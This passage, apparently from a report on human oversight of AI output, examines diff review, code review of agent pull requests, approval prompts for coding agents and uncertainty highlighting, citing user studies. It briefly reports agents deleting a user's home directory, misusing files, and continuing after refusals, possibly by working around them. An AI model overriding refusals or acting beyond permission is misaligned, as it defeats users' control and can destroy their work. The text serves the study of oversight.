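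These figures come from a stress test, as Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* points out. Few people split and merge the same ledger for 20 rounds without looking at it, and Laban told IT Brew that the scores don't reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction. On the other hand, the method can miss errors that cancel out. A model that converts the ledger to euros at the wrong rate and back at the same rate gets a perfect score, even though the figures in the euro version are wrong.

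The results are also ageing, since the newest model tested dates from March 2026 and no scores for later models are known. Scores rose quickly in the 16 months between the versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 in the table above, so current models probably do better. The size of that improvement matters to anyone deciding whether to read the diffs.

### Whose words are they?

A shared document can also change how people feel about the result. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace asked 23 visitors at a Sydney museum to write a very short science fiction story with an AI. Twelve had only a chat window, while the other eleven also had a text editor next to it that both they and the AI could write in.

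People with the editor said more often than people with the chat window that the story contained their own words, and less often that the AI had done most of the work. With so few participants, none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant, but the written comments were consistent with them. One person with the chat window answered "Everything" when asked what the AI had contributed. Another compared the process to giving someone a cake recipe and letting them bake it, and said it felt like cheating. People with the editor were more likely to write something themselves and ask the AI to improve it, though one of them still felt the style was no longer her own.

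Ocampo and colleagues asked about involvement and enjoyment but didn't count errors, so their study doesn't establish their suggestion that a shared editor can reduce the risk of over-reliance. Feeling that a text is hers might make a person read it more critically or trust it more.

In their follow-up study, 25 people used an improved version in which the AI could change single words instead of replacing the whole text. The participants generally enjoyed it, but they had trouble telling which edits were the AI's and asked for a revision history. Tracked changes would have shown them which edits were the AI's. Without tracked changes, a shared editor can give people a stronger sense of authorship while making it harder to find the sentences they didn't write.

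### Correct changes in a wrong document

When software computes a diff from two versions of a text, the diff marks every changed word, whatever the AI wrote in its summary of the changes. Unmarked text is identical to the earlier version, so a diff is very good for checking whether the AI changed something it shouldn't have.

It is much worse at showing what the AI should have changed and didn't. Suppose the pharmacist's leaflet reads:

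> Patients take 15 mg daily, as three 5 mg tablets with breakfast. A 30-day course is 90 tablets. Store below 52°C.

The recommended dose goes up from 15 mg to 20 mg, and she asks the AI to update the leaflet. The AI changes only that number. The diff shows one change, which is what she asked for, and she accepts it.

The leaflet now has three errors, all in unmarked text. Patients who follow it will take three tablets when they need four, because the AI didn't make a change that the new dose required. Nobody recalculated the total for the course, which should be 120 tablets. The storage temperature was wrong from the start because someone had typed 52 instead of 25. An approval rate or a count of rejected edits would record this as a success, because the AI proposed one edit and it was correct.

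A spreadsheet formula would have updated the total, but in prose, software can't tell that 90 depends on 15 unless a person or a model works it out. Searching for the old dose wouldn't help, because 15 doesn't appear anywhere else. A language model could list the sentences that a change might affect, and the editor could mark them in a different colour from the changes. This would have the same problem as InkSync's flag, since a model that failed to update the tablets may also fail to list them.

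The pharmacist could instead write down the changes she expects before looking at the diff: the dose, the number of tablets and the size of the course. She would then see that two of the three are missing from it. This takes a minute and needs no new software, but she would find only the consequences she thinks of. She would have to read the leaflet to find the storage temperature.

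## Code changes reviewed as diffs

One line of a program can depend on another in a file that nobody has opened for years, but a diff shows only the lines that changed. Programmers still rely on diffs to check each other's work, and they now use them to check coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. A pharmacist checking a leaflet has the same problem on a smaller scale, but programmers can also run the code to test it.

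### Two chances to catch a mistake

When an agent finishes a task in a code editor, the programmer usually sees a diff. According to its November 2025 documentation, the editor Cursor shows added and deleted lines in different colours (conventionally green and red), with some unchanged lines around them for context. The programmer can accept or reject single lines, the current file or the whole change. To keep most of a change, she rejects the lines she doesn't want and clicks "Accept all". Many tools also let her accept or reject a whole *hunk*, a block of adjacent changed lines.

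These options let the reviewer choose how much code she judges at a time. She can accept 600 lines with one click or go through them in 40 hunks with 40 clicks, but the number of clicks doesn't show how much she read.

The change gets a second review if the developer proposes it to her team as a *pull request*, a set of changes that others can comment on and approve before someone merges it into the shared code. The reviewer is usually a colleague who hasn't seen the conversation with the agent and has to judge the change from the diff and a short description. Some agents open pull requests themselves, in which case the reviewer may be the first person to look at the code.

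### A late fee in the wrong unit

Suppose a library's software calculates late fees in dollars. A programmer asks an agent to switch to whole cents, because fractions of a dollar can cause rounding errors. The agent changes two files:

```
fees.py
  def late_fee(days):
-     return days * 0.25
+     return days * 25

receipts.py
-     total = late_fee(days)
+     total = late_fee(days) / 100
```

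Both hunks are right. The fee is 25 cents a day, and the receipt code now divides the result by 100 to convert it to dollars. The programmer accepts the change and a colleague approves it.

A third file, reminders.py, writes emails to borrowers. It also calls late_fee and puts a dollar sign in front of the result. The agent didn't change this file, so it isn't in the diff. A borrower whose book is three days late now gets a reminder to pay $75.00 instead of $0.75.

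The programmer could reread the diff many times without finding this mistake. She has to check what else uses late_fee, which she could do in seconds by searching for the name. An automated test of the reminder emails would also catch the mistake, if there were one. The agent could have made it easier to find by renaming the function late_fee_cents. The reminder program would then have stopped with an error when it called the old name, which is inconvenient but better than sending wrong bills.

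Accepting changes hunk by hunk can create a mistake that the agent didn't make. If the programmer keeps the first hunk and rejects the second because the division looks pointless, the receipts will be wrong too. Even if the agent tested the two hunks together, nobody has tested the first one alone.

### One change or two

Programmers often advise each other to keep pull requests small and to put unrelated changes in separate ones. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this advice on human-written code. The 28 participants (12 professional developers and 16 graduate students) first added three features to a small arcade game so that they would know the program. Then everyone reviewed the same two changes to it, which covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three defects planted by the researchers. One change gave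 an enemy new behaviour, and the other reorganised code that all the enemies shared. Half the participants got both changes in one pull request, and the other half got them in separate pull requests.

| Total for 14 reviewers | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found (of 42) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |

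The detection rate was slightly lower when the change was split, but the difference could easily be chance. With only 28 reviewers, the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm from splitting. Only one reviewer found the hardest of the three defects.

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and it depends on how the researchers sorted the comments. Any comment that didn't identify a planted defect counted as either a false alarm or a suggested improvement, and the first author decided which. Reviewers of the split change wrote 20 such comments in total, compared with 13 from the other reviewers. If a few of their suggestions had counted as false alarms, their advantage would have disappeared.

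In one of the false alarms, a reviewer objected that only one class (a unit of the program) used a certain method, when other classes used it too. The reviewer had misjudged code outside the changed lines, as had the colleague who approved the late fee and missed an error. Splitting a pull request doesn't show reviewers that code, and it could make the problem worse if one half of a change breaks something in the other.

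The change used in the experiment was also fairly small to begin with. An agent can easily produce a thousand-line change, and splitting that might help much more than splitting a change of a hundred lines.

### The file at the bottom of the list

GitHub, where many programmers review pull requests, lists changed files alphabetically, so a file's name determines how much a reviewer has read before reaching it. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether this order matters, again with human-written code. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files as they normally would. The participants didn't know that the first and last files each contained a planted defect.

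One defect was in a discount rule. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge twice the right amount for shipping to the UK. The researchers renamed the files so that 56 people saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and 50 people saw them the other way round.

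| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The effect was statistically significant for the discount rule but not for the missing break. The chance of finding the discount defect fell from 61% to 36%, or by about two fifths. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds. That figure is larger because odds divide the number of reviewers who found the defect by the number who didn't (34 to 22 and 18 to 32). These figures cover only the two planted defects and don't measure whether reviewers also raised more false alarms about the file at the top.

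The participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most of them didn't think a file's position had affected whether they found the defects, so asking reviewers is not a good way to find out whether the layout affects them.

In ordinary projects the pattern seems to be weaker. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) checked whether files in 330,343 pull requests later needed bug fixes. The share that did rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. This is a crude measure of what reviewers missed, because it counts more than half of all files as buggy. Also, a file can be thirtieth only in a very large pull request, which may be riskier for other reasons. Rahman and colleagues also found that bug rates were lowest in pull requests of around ten files and higher in very small and very large ones. They suggest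 that a very small change may give the reviewer too little context, which would fit the late-fee example.

The effect of file order probably carries over to AI-written code, because both the experiment and the project data concern the reviewer's attention more than the author's habits. A tool could list the riskiest files first and leave safer ones for last, but this helps only if the tool or the agent can identify the risky files. The agent presumably didn't identify reminders.py as at risk, since it left the file unchanged.

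### Following the calls

Some newer tools arrange changes by how the parts of a program depend on each other. *CG-Diff* (2026) organises a diff around the call graph, a map of which functions call which. In its user study, seven people with code review experience each reviewed one pull request in the new layout and one on GitHub. Afterwards they summarised each change, described how they would split it up, and said how confident they were that they had seen most of the changed code. But a reviewer could see all the changed code and still miss the wrong reminders, because reminders.py contains no changed code. A call graph would help reviewers catch them only if it also showed unchanged callers.

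*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) puts a graph of the program next to the chat with the agent, so that the programmer can follow changes as the agent makes them and afterwards. It randomly assigned eight people to the full interface and eight to the same interface without the graph. The comparison is fair, but groups of eight are too small to detect any but very large differences. If two people in one group found a bug, at least seven in the other would have to find it for the difference to be statistically significant.

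Researchers could test whether such layouts help by planting some errors in the changed lines and others in unchanged code that depends on them, then comparing the layouts on each kind of error. They would need many more reviewers than either of these studies had. A single overall score would not be enough, because a call graph might well help reviewers with the errors outside the diff and make no difference to the rest.

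### Twice the pull requests

Experiments on how reviewers behave matter less if nobody has time to review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

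Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI doesn't necessarily account for the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it, and other things at the company changed too. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

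Review changed much more than the output figures suggest:

| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times. Suppose the company earlier had 100 pull requests, 11 of them with no human review. It would now have 310, about 99 of them with no human review, which is nine times as many. Human reviewers did more work in total, but most of the extra work was approval without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

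A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, but the approval doesn't show whether they did. If reviewers had read twice as much code with the same scrutiny, they should have written more comments, unless the code had become much better.

There is little sign that reviewers were less strict with code because an AI had written it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the ones labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The labels weren't assigned at random, so harder tasks may explain some of these differences. Still, volume looks like a better explanation for the thinner review than blind trust in AI.

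### Why flat revert rates prove little

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble. If thinner review had let through many more bad changes, one might expect more reverts. At this company, reverts stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The share of pull requests eventually merged fell only a little, from 91% to 85%. One could conclude from these figures that the missing reviews had made little difference.

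The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because lax reviewers merge more changes. The revert rate is better evidence, but it depends on how many changes were faulty to begin with as well as on how well people review them. Suppose 10% of changes used to be faulty and reviewers caught 70% of those, so 3% of all changes were faulty and got through. If better AI models reduced the faulty share to 6% while hurried reviewers caught only 50%, 3% would still get through, and the revert rate would stay flat despite the 20-point drop in the reviewers' detection rate.

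Many faults never lead to a revert. When a borrower complains about a $75 reminder, the programmer will probably add "/ 100" to reminders.py and merge that as a bug fix, because undoing the switch to cents would bring the rounding errors back. A fault in code that runs once a year may not show up for months. Somebody also has to notice the fault and trace it to a particular change, which is harder when fewer people have read the code.

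The number of reverts can rise even if the revert rate stays flat. A team that reverts 2% of its pull requests will revert 20 out of 1,000 and 40 out of 2,000. At this company, the number of reverts per developer rose with AI use, by a factor of 1.4 at the level of use reached in April 2026, while the number of pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6. He and his colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature within one or two weeks of merging an AI-labelled pull request. That is mildly reassuring, but this check would miss a fault that surfaced after a month or that a colleague fixed.

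None of this shows that more faults got through, since automated tests and AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. The company may also have been right to spend its engineers' time elsewhere. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower problems, such as code that is harder to maintain. To learn whether its reviewers still catch mistakes, the company would have to test them directly, for example with planted errors.

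### How people review agents in public

Public projects also often lack a record of human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked at 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had been reviewed only by AI agents, and the remaining 16% had visible human involvement.

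Those figures mostly reflect which projects are in the sample, rather than neglect of AI-written code in particular. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. The true rates of human review are higher by an unknown amount, because the researchers had to count silent approvals as no review.

When a pull request came from an agent, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as requests to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% when it came from a person. Even the remaining comments, which the researchers class as human review, include "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks". A project that measures oversight by counting comments will therefore include many that have little to do with finding errors.

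*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, each attached to a particular block of changed code. Conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code. This may not mean that they reviewed it more carefully. The difference is only about one extra comment in every five conversations, because conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, and the count includes the agent's own replies. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then admitted that it couldn't create one, and the reviewer spent much of the exchange finding out what the agent could do.

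Requests for clarification, such as asking why the author had removed something, also made up a smaller share of human reviewers' comments on AI-written code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). Some reviewers may have had less to ask because they had set the agent's task themselves, and others may not have expected a useful answer. A question like "What else uses this function?" would have prevented the problem with the library's reminders.

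Zhong and colleagues' data also suggest that AI reviewers, which took over much of the work at He's company, don't simply replace human ones. Programmers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. They may have rejected the other AI suggestions because they were poor, or ignored them because they felt comfortable ignoring a bot. The effect on catching errors is much the same in either case, because even a correct warning doesn't help if programmers ignore it.

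In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones. But respondents reported doing largely the same kinds of checks on both. Lower trust helps reviewers find errors only if it changes how they check the code.

### Harder work that doesn't feel harder

Reviewers who can't follow a diff often ask a chatbot to explain the code. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured how this affects mental load. Twenty computer science students each read six short Java programs, three with access to Google's Gemini and three without, and answered four questions about each program. Throughout, a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds, and the students pressed a button as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when their mental load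 is higher, so the delay gives a running measure of it.

With Gemini available, the students took 11.2% longer to respond. The researchers had excluded the periods when students were typing, so typing doesn't explain the delay. Responses were still 6.9% slower during the questions, when the students no longer had access to the chatbot. But their ratings of workload and difficulty didn't change significantly. Their understanding didn't improve either. They averaged 3.22 correct answers out of four with Gemini and 3.23 without it, although many had perfect scores, so the questions may have been too easy to show a benefit.

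White and colleagues' explanation is that the students had to judge what the chatbot said about the code as well as read it. Roughly a quarter of the students described relying on the AI's explanation instead of reading the code, and one said this made them miss important information.

The participants were students reading programs of 30 to 70 lines, with no diffs or planted bugs, so the experiment doesn't show that AI explanations make reviewers miss more errors. With only 20 people, it could also have failed to detect a small change in how hard the work felt. If the result holds for professionals, though, reviewers who stop only when they feel tired could keep approving changes well after their attention starts to slip.

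## Approval prompts before each action of a coding agent

A coding agent may run dozens of commands on the programmer's computer before it hands over a diff. It searches folders, installs packages, runs tests and sometimes deletes things, and many of these actions do not appear in the diff. Many agents therefore ask for permission before an action. The user sees the proposed command or file change and can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind.

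Approval prompts are a form of stepwise generation in which each piece is an action. Their main advantage over diffs is that the user can block a harmful action before it runs. But she has to predict what a command will do instead of seeing what it changed.

Coding agents differ in which actions require the user's approval. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared the default settings of six coding tools. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked for approval before changing a project file with their built-in editing tools, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor made such changes without asking. For shell commands (typed instructions that can start any program on the computer), most of the six had built-in lists of patterns for separating safe commands from doubtful ones.

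### The command without its consequences

Suppose the library's programmer has an agent switch the late fees from dollars to cents, this time with prompts turned on. She gets four requests:

1. Change a line in fees.py.
2. Change a line in receipts.py.
3. Run the automated tests.
4. Run `python3 reset_db.py`.

The first two requests come with a small diff, and the third is routine. Then a test fails, and the agent's fourth request is to run a script that empties the database and fills it with sample data. A setting in another file determines whether the script empties the test database or the real one, which holds every loan. The prompt shows only the script's name. She can open the script and trace the setting, which might take two minutes, or press Enter as she did for the first three requests.

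Zhong, Liao and colleagues found this problem in some of the 290 public reports they collected of agents misusing files. Their example is a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks harmless but authorises whatever the script contains. Longer commands can also be hard to judge. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, and the prompt showed a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. One option was to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command that made the replacement. That command can also rewrite other files, so a user who chose this option to get past one harmless edit would also skip the prompt for later edits.

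Most approval prompts show a bare command on a single line. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most informative displays are plan summaries and the diffs that accompany file edits.

A refusal may also cover less than the user thinks. There are many ways to delete a file, so refusing one command doesn't stop the agent from deleting the file another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

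### One dangerous command per tester

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest known test of whether people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

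Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, a detection rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That drop looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The drop may also come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Only testers with long sessions reached 50 prompts, and they may have been quicker to click or had more trouble with the task. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the command, or how many testers were in each group. Giving everyone a session of the same length and planting the command at a random point would separate tiredness from differences between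 people.

The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they were in a test environment with none of their own files at stake. A person can sensibly approve a risky command on a machine that nobody needs. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the study gives no false alarm rate.

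Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was testing its own replacement for the prompts, an automated check that reviews actions in the user's place. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, and on 22 October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

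Repeating the study independently in people's real working environments would be more useful than any further argument about the company's motives. Still, the study would need a very large flaw for 13.6% to be reassuring.

Prompts can be worth answering even when the detection rate is low, because the loss from a dangerous command can be enormous. Suppose one command in a thousand would destroy a week's work, or 2,400 minutes. By the inequality from the first section, reading a prompt saves *h* × 0.001 × 2,400 minutes on average. That is about 24 seconds per prompt at the start of a session, with a detection rate of 17%, and about 7 seconds by the end, with a rate of 5%. Reading a command and getting back to work could easily take a programmer longer than 7 seconds, so in this invented case the prompt is worth answering only early in the session.

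### How people say they answer

After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

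Of the respondents, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Anthropic's testers were different people in a different setting, but their results are a reason to doubt that this extra care catches much.

Many users arrange to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts Python or a similar program. Such programs can do almost anything, so in practice the rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed.

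These choices are not necessarily settled preferences. Salerno and colleagues point out that people who keep clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, and that tools which learn from past approvals could turn approvals given in that state into permanent rules. One of their interviewees often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something.

### Why people reject plans

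In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for the work. Anthropic presents this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than permission prompts.

A plan is probably easier to check than a single command because it covers more of the work and describes what the agent is trying to do. A programmer who reads "empty the database and load sample data" may ask which database, while `python3 reset_db.py` gives her much less to think about. She also usually sees the plan before the work starts, when she still remembers what she asked for and hasn't answered twenty other requests.

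But the two percentages could differ this much even if people were equally attentive to plans and commands. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands deserved rejection, and users rejected exactly those, their judgement would be perfect in both cases and the rates would match Anthropic's. Most commands in a coding session are harmless searches and tests, whereas there are many reasonable ways to plan a piece of work, and the agent may well pick one the user doesn't want.

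The tester study is strong evidence that people don't pay perfect attention to commands. It doesn't show how attentive they are to plans, because nobody planted a dangerous step in one. People who ask for a plan may also already be more careful than other users. A fair comparison would show half the participants a dangerous step in a plan and the other half the same step as a command.

People may also reject plans for reasons that have little to do with danger. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch the first two problems, and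 sometimes the third.

Reviewing a plan is a poor way to catch mistakes in carrying it out. In one of the reports that Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unquoted tilde as that directory. A reviewer would have seen a correct plan to delete a stray file. Reviewing plans might have helped with many of the 76 reports in which an agent pursued the wrong goal, but probably with few of the 27 in which it used a tool incorrectly.

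An agent can also ask for confirmation at a few selected points instead of before every action. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred this to confirming the agent's work only at the end, and it took less time overall. It saved the most time when the agent had made a mistake early on. Most participants also had the impression that these checks reduced errors. The comparison didn't include a prompt before every action.

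### When two in five actions go too far

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action refused about 60% of those seven.

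The prompts in this experiment described each action in plain language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money. No participant had to answer more than 18 of them. Almost two in five prompts concerned an action that went too far, nearly twice the share of errors in the maze experiments. This high share should have kept participants alert. The experiment can't show which of these conditions mattered most.

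The 60% also partly reflects personal preference. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Twelve let it read private messages, and twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Another 35 participants set rules before the day began. They chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, and people might answer each prompt more carefully when there are fewer.

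They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. When they saw a prompt about one of these actions, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Part of that gap arose because people who had chosen "never" got no prompt, which left the more willing ones to answer. But the 40% block rate includes the actions their rules blocked automatically, so they still did worse overall. Yan also recruited some of this group separately after the random assignment, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

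Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Both groups reported high control, even though one let more unrequested actions through. Fewer prompts may well reduce fatigue over a working week, but this experiment provides no evidence that people will judge the remaining prompts better.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues also asked developers how closely they reviewed an agent's code and its approval requests. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

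The 61% sounds worse than it is, because it counts everyone who often skipped close review for at least one of the seven types of action in the survey. For any single type, the share ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected services. Skipping close review can also be reasonable when the action is familiar and safe, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, but it is harder to defend when the agent is reading passwords.

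Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give agents riskier work may come across more incidents, so the gap doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

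For four types of action, including destructive commands and reading sensitive files, developers who inspected diffs were less likely than others to approve without checking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. It could equally be that careful developers are more likely both to inspect diffs and to check actions before approving them.

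These findings depend on what developers said about themselves and on who ended up in the sample. The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. Most submissions came through social media and referrals, with an offer of six dollars, and the researchers removed 251 of these because the respondents had finished in under 13 minutes. This screening was probably necessary, since paid surveys attract bots and careless respondents, but it may also have removed some fast, honest people. The main estimates pointed in the same direction among the 79 respondents from Prolific, a paid research panel, where the time limit removed nobody. Nearly two thirds of the final sample lived in the United States. The survey is good evidence that a developer can have one of the two habits without the other, but weaker evidence of how common this is among developers in general.

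The survey also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and 175 gave usable answers. Two thirds wanted agents to work more reliably, and 59% wanted at least one of the following: to see what the agent does and why, to limit what it can reach, or to be able to undo its mistakes. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it were hard for the agent to create "a large, silent failure". But only 41 of the 203 respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

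### From approving to interrupting

Some users may stop approving each action because they would rather watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked for this in records of Claude Code use. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of Claude's turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced people (a turn is a stretch of work between one stop and the next).

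Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let it work and intervene when necessary. That seems plausible and fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

The difference between new and experienced users may have other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users may have approved each action only because they hadn't yet changed the settings. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start.

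The interruption rate doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes, because they also interrupt for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Some interruptions no doubt stopped serious mistakes, but the records don't show how many mistakes went by without an interruption.

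Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its later tester study supports the claim. A person could comply with a rule requiring 200 approvals a day without reading any of the prompts.

Watching an agent often reveals harm only after it has happened, because an agent can delete a folder faster than anyone can reach for the keyboard. In the file-misuse reports, 40% of the harmful cases involved permanent harm, counting only those where Zhong, Liao and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files. They propose YoloFS, which keeps an agent's file changes separate from the originals until the user accepts them, so the user can judge what a command did instead of guessing what it will do. In 11 test tasks with hidden side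 effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. YoloFS still prompts the user before opening sensitive files, because undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a password and sent it somewhere.

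## Marks that tell readers where to look

People who have to approve every command of a coding agent often stop reading the prompts. A designer can instead mark the few pieces that most need checking, for example by highlighting a doubtful word or underlining a quotation in red. InkSync's warning about new information was one such mark. The reader still does a spot-check, but the software chooses where. How well this works depends on whether the marks fall on the errors and on what the reader does with everything that isn't marked.

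### Four signals for placing the marks

The easiest signal to obtain is *token probability*. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it calculates the probability of every possible next token. Software can record the probability of each chosen token and highlight the improbable ones.

A low probability often means only that there were several good ways to continue. In *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) watched five people look up facts with a language model. One participant pointed out that "footballer" can get a low probability because "football player" would have worked as well. A worse problem is that a model that has learned a false fact may state it with high probability, so the false statement gets no highlight.

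Software can also predict which tokens a user will change. It learns from people's edits to earlier output, so it can catch mistakes that the model makes confidently, as long as people have corrected similar ones before.

Cheng and colleagues' own system, RELIC, asks the model the same question many times and splits one answer into separate claims. Another language model then counts how many of the other answers support or contradict each claim, so "footballer" and "football player" count as agreement. If the answers give three different birthplaces, the system highlights the birthplace and lists the alternatives.

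Ten people used RELIC to correct a biography of Don Featherstone, the creator of the pink plastic flamingo. Some made doubtful claims less precise instead of deleting them. For example, two participants changed his birthplace to "Massachusetts" when the answers named different towns there. This is a sensible way to use a mark, because the vaguer claim is more likely to be true. But the study had no comparison group and didn't report how many errors people found. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, for instance because its information is out of date.

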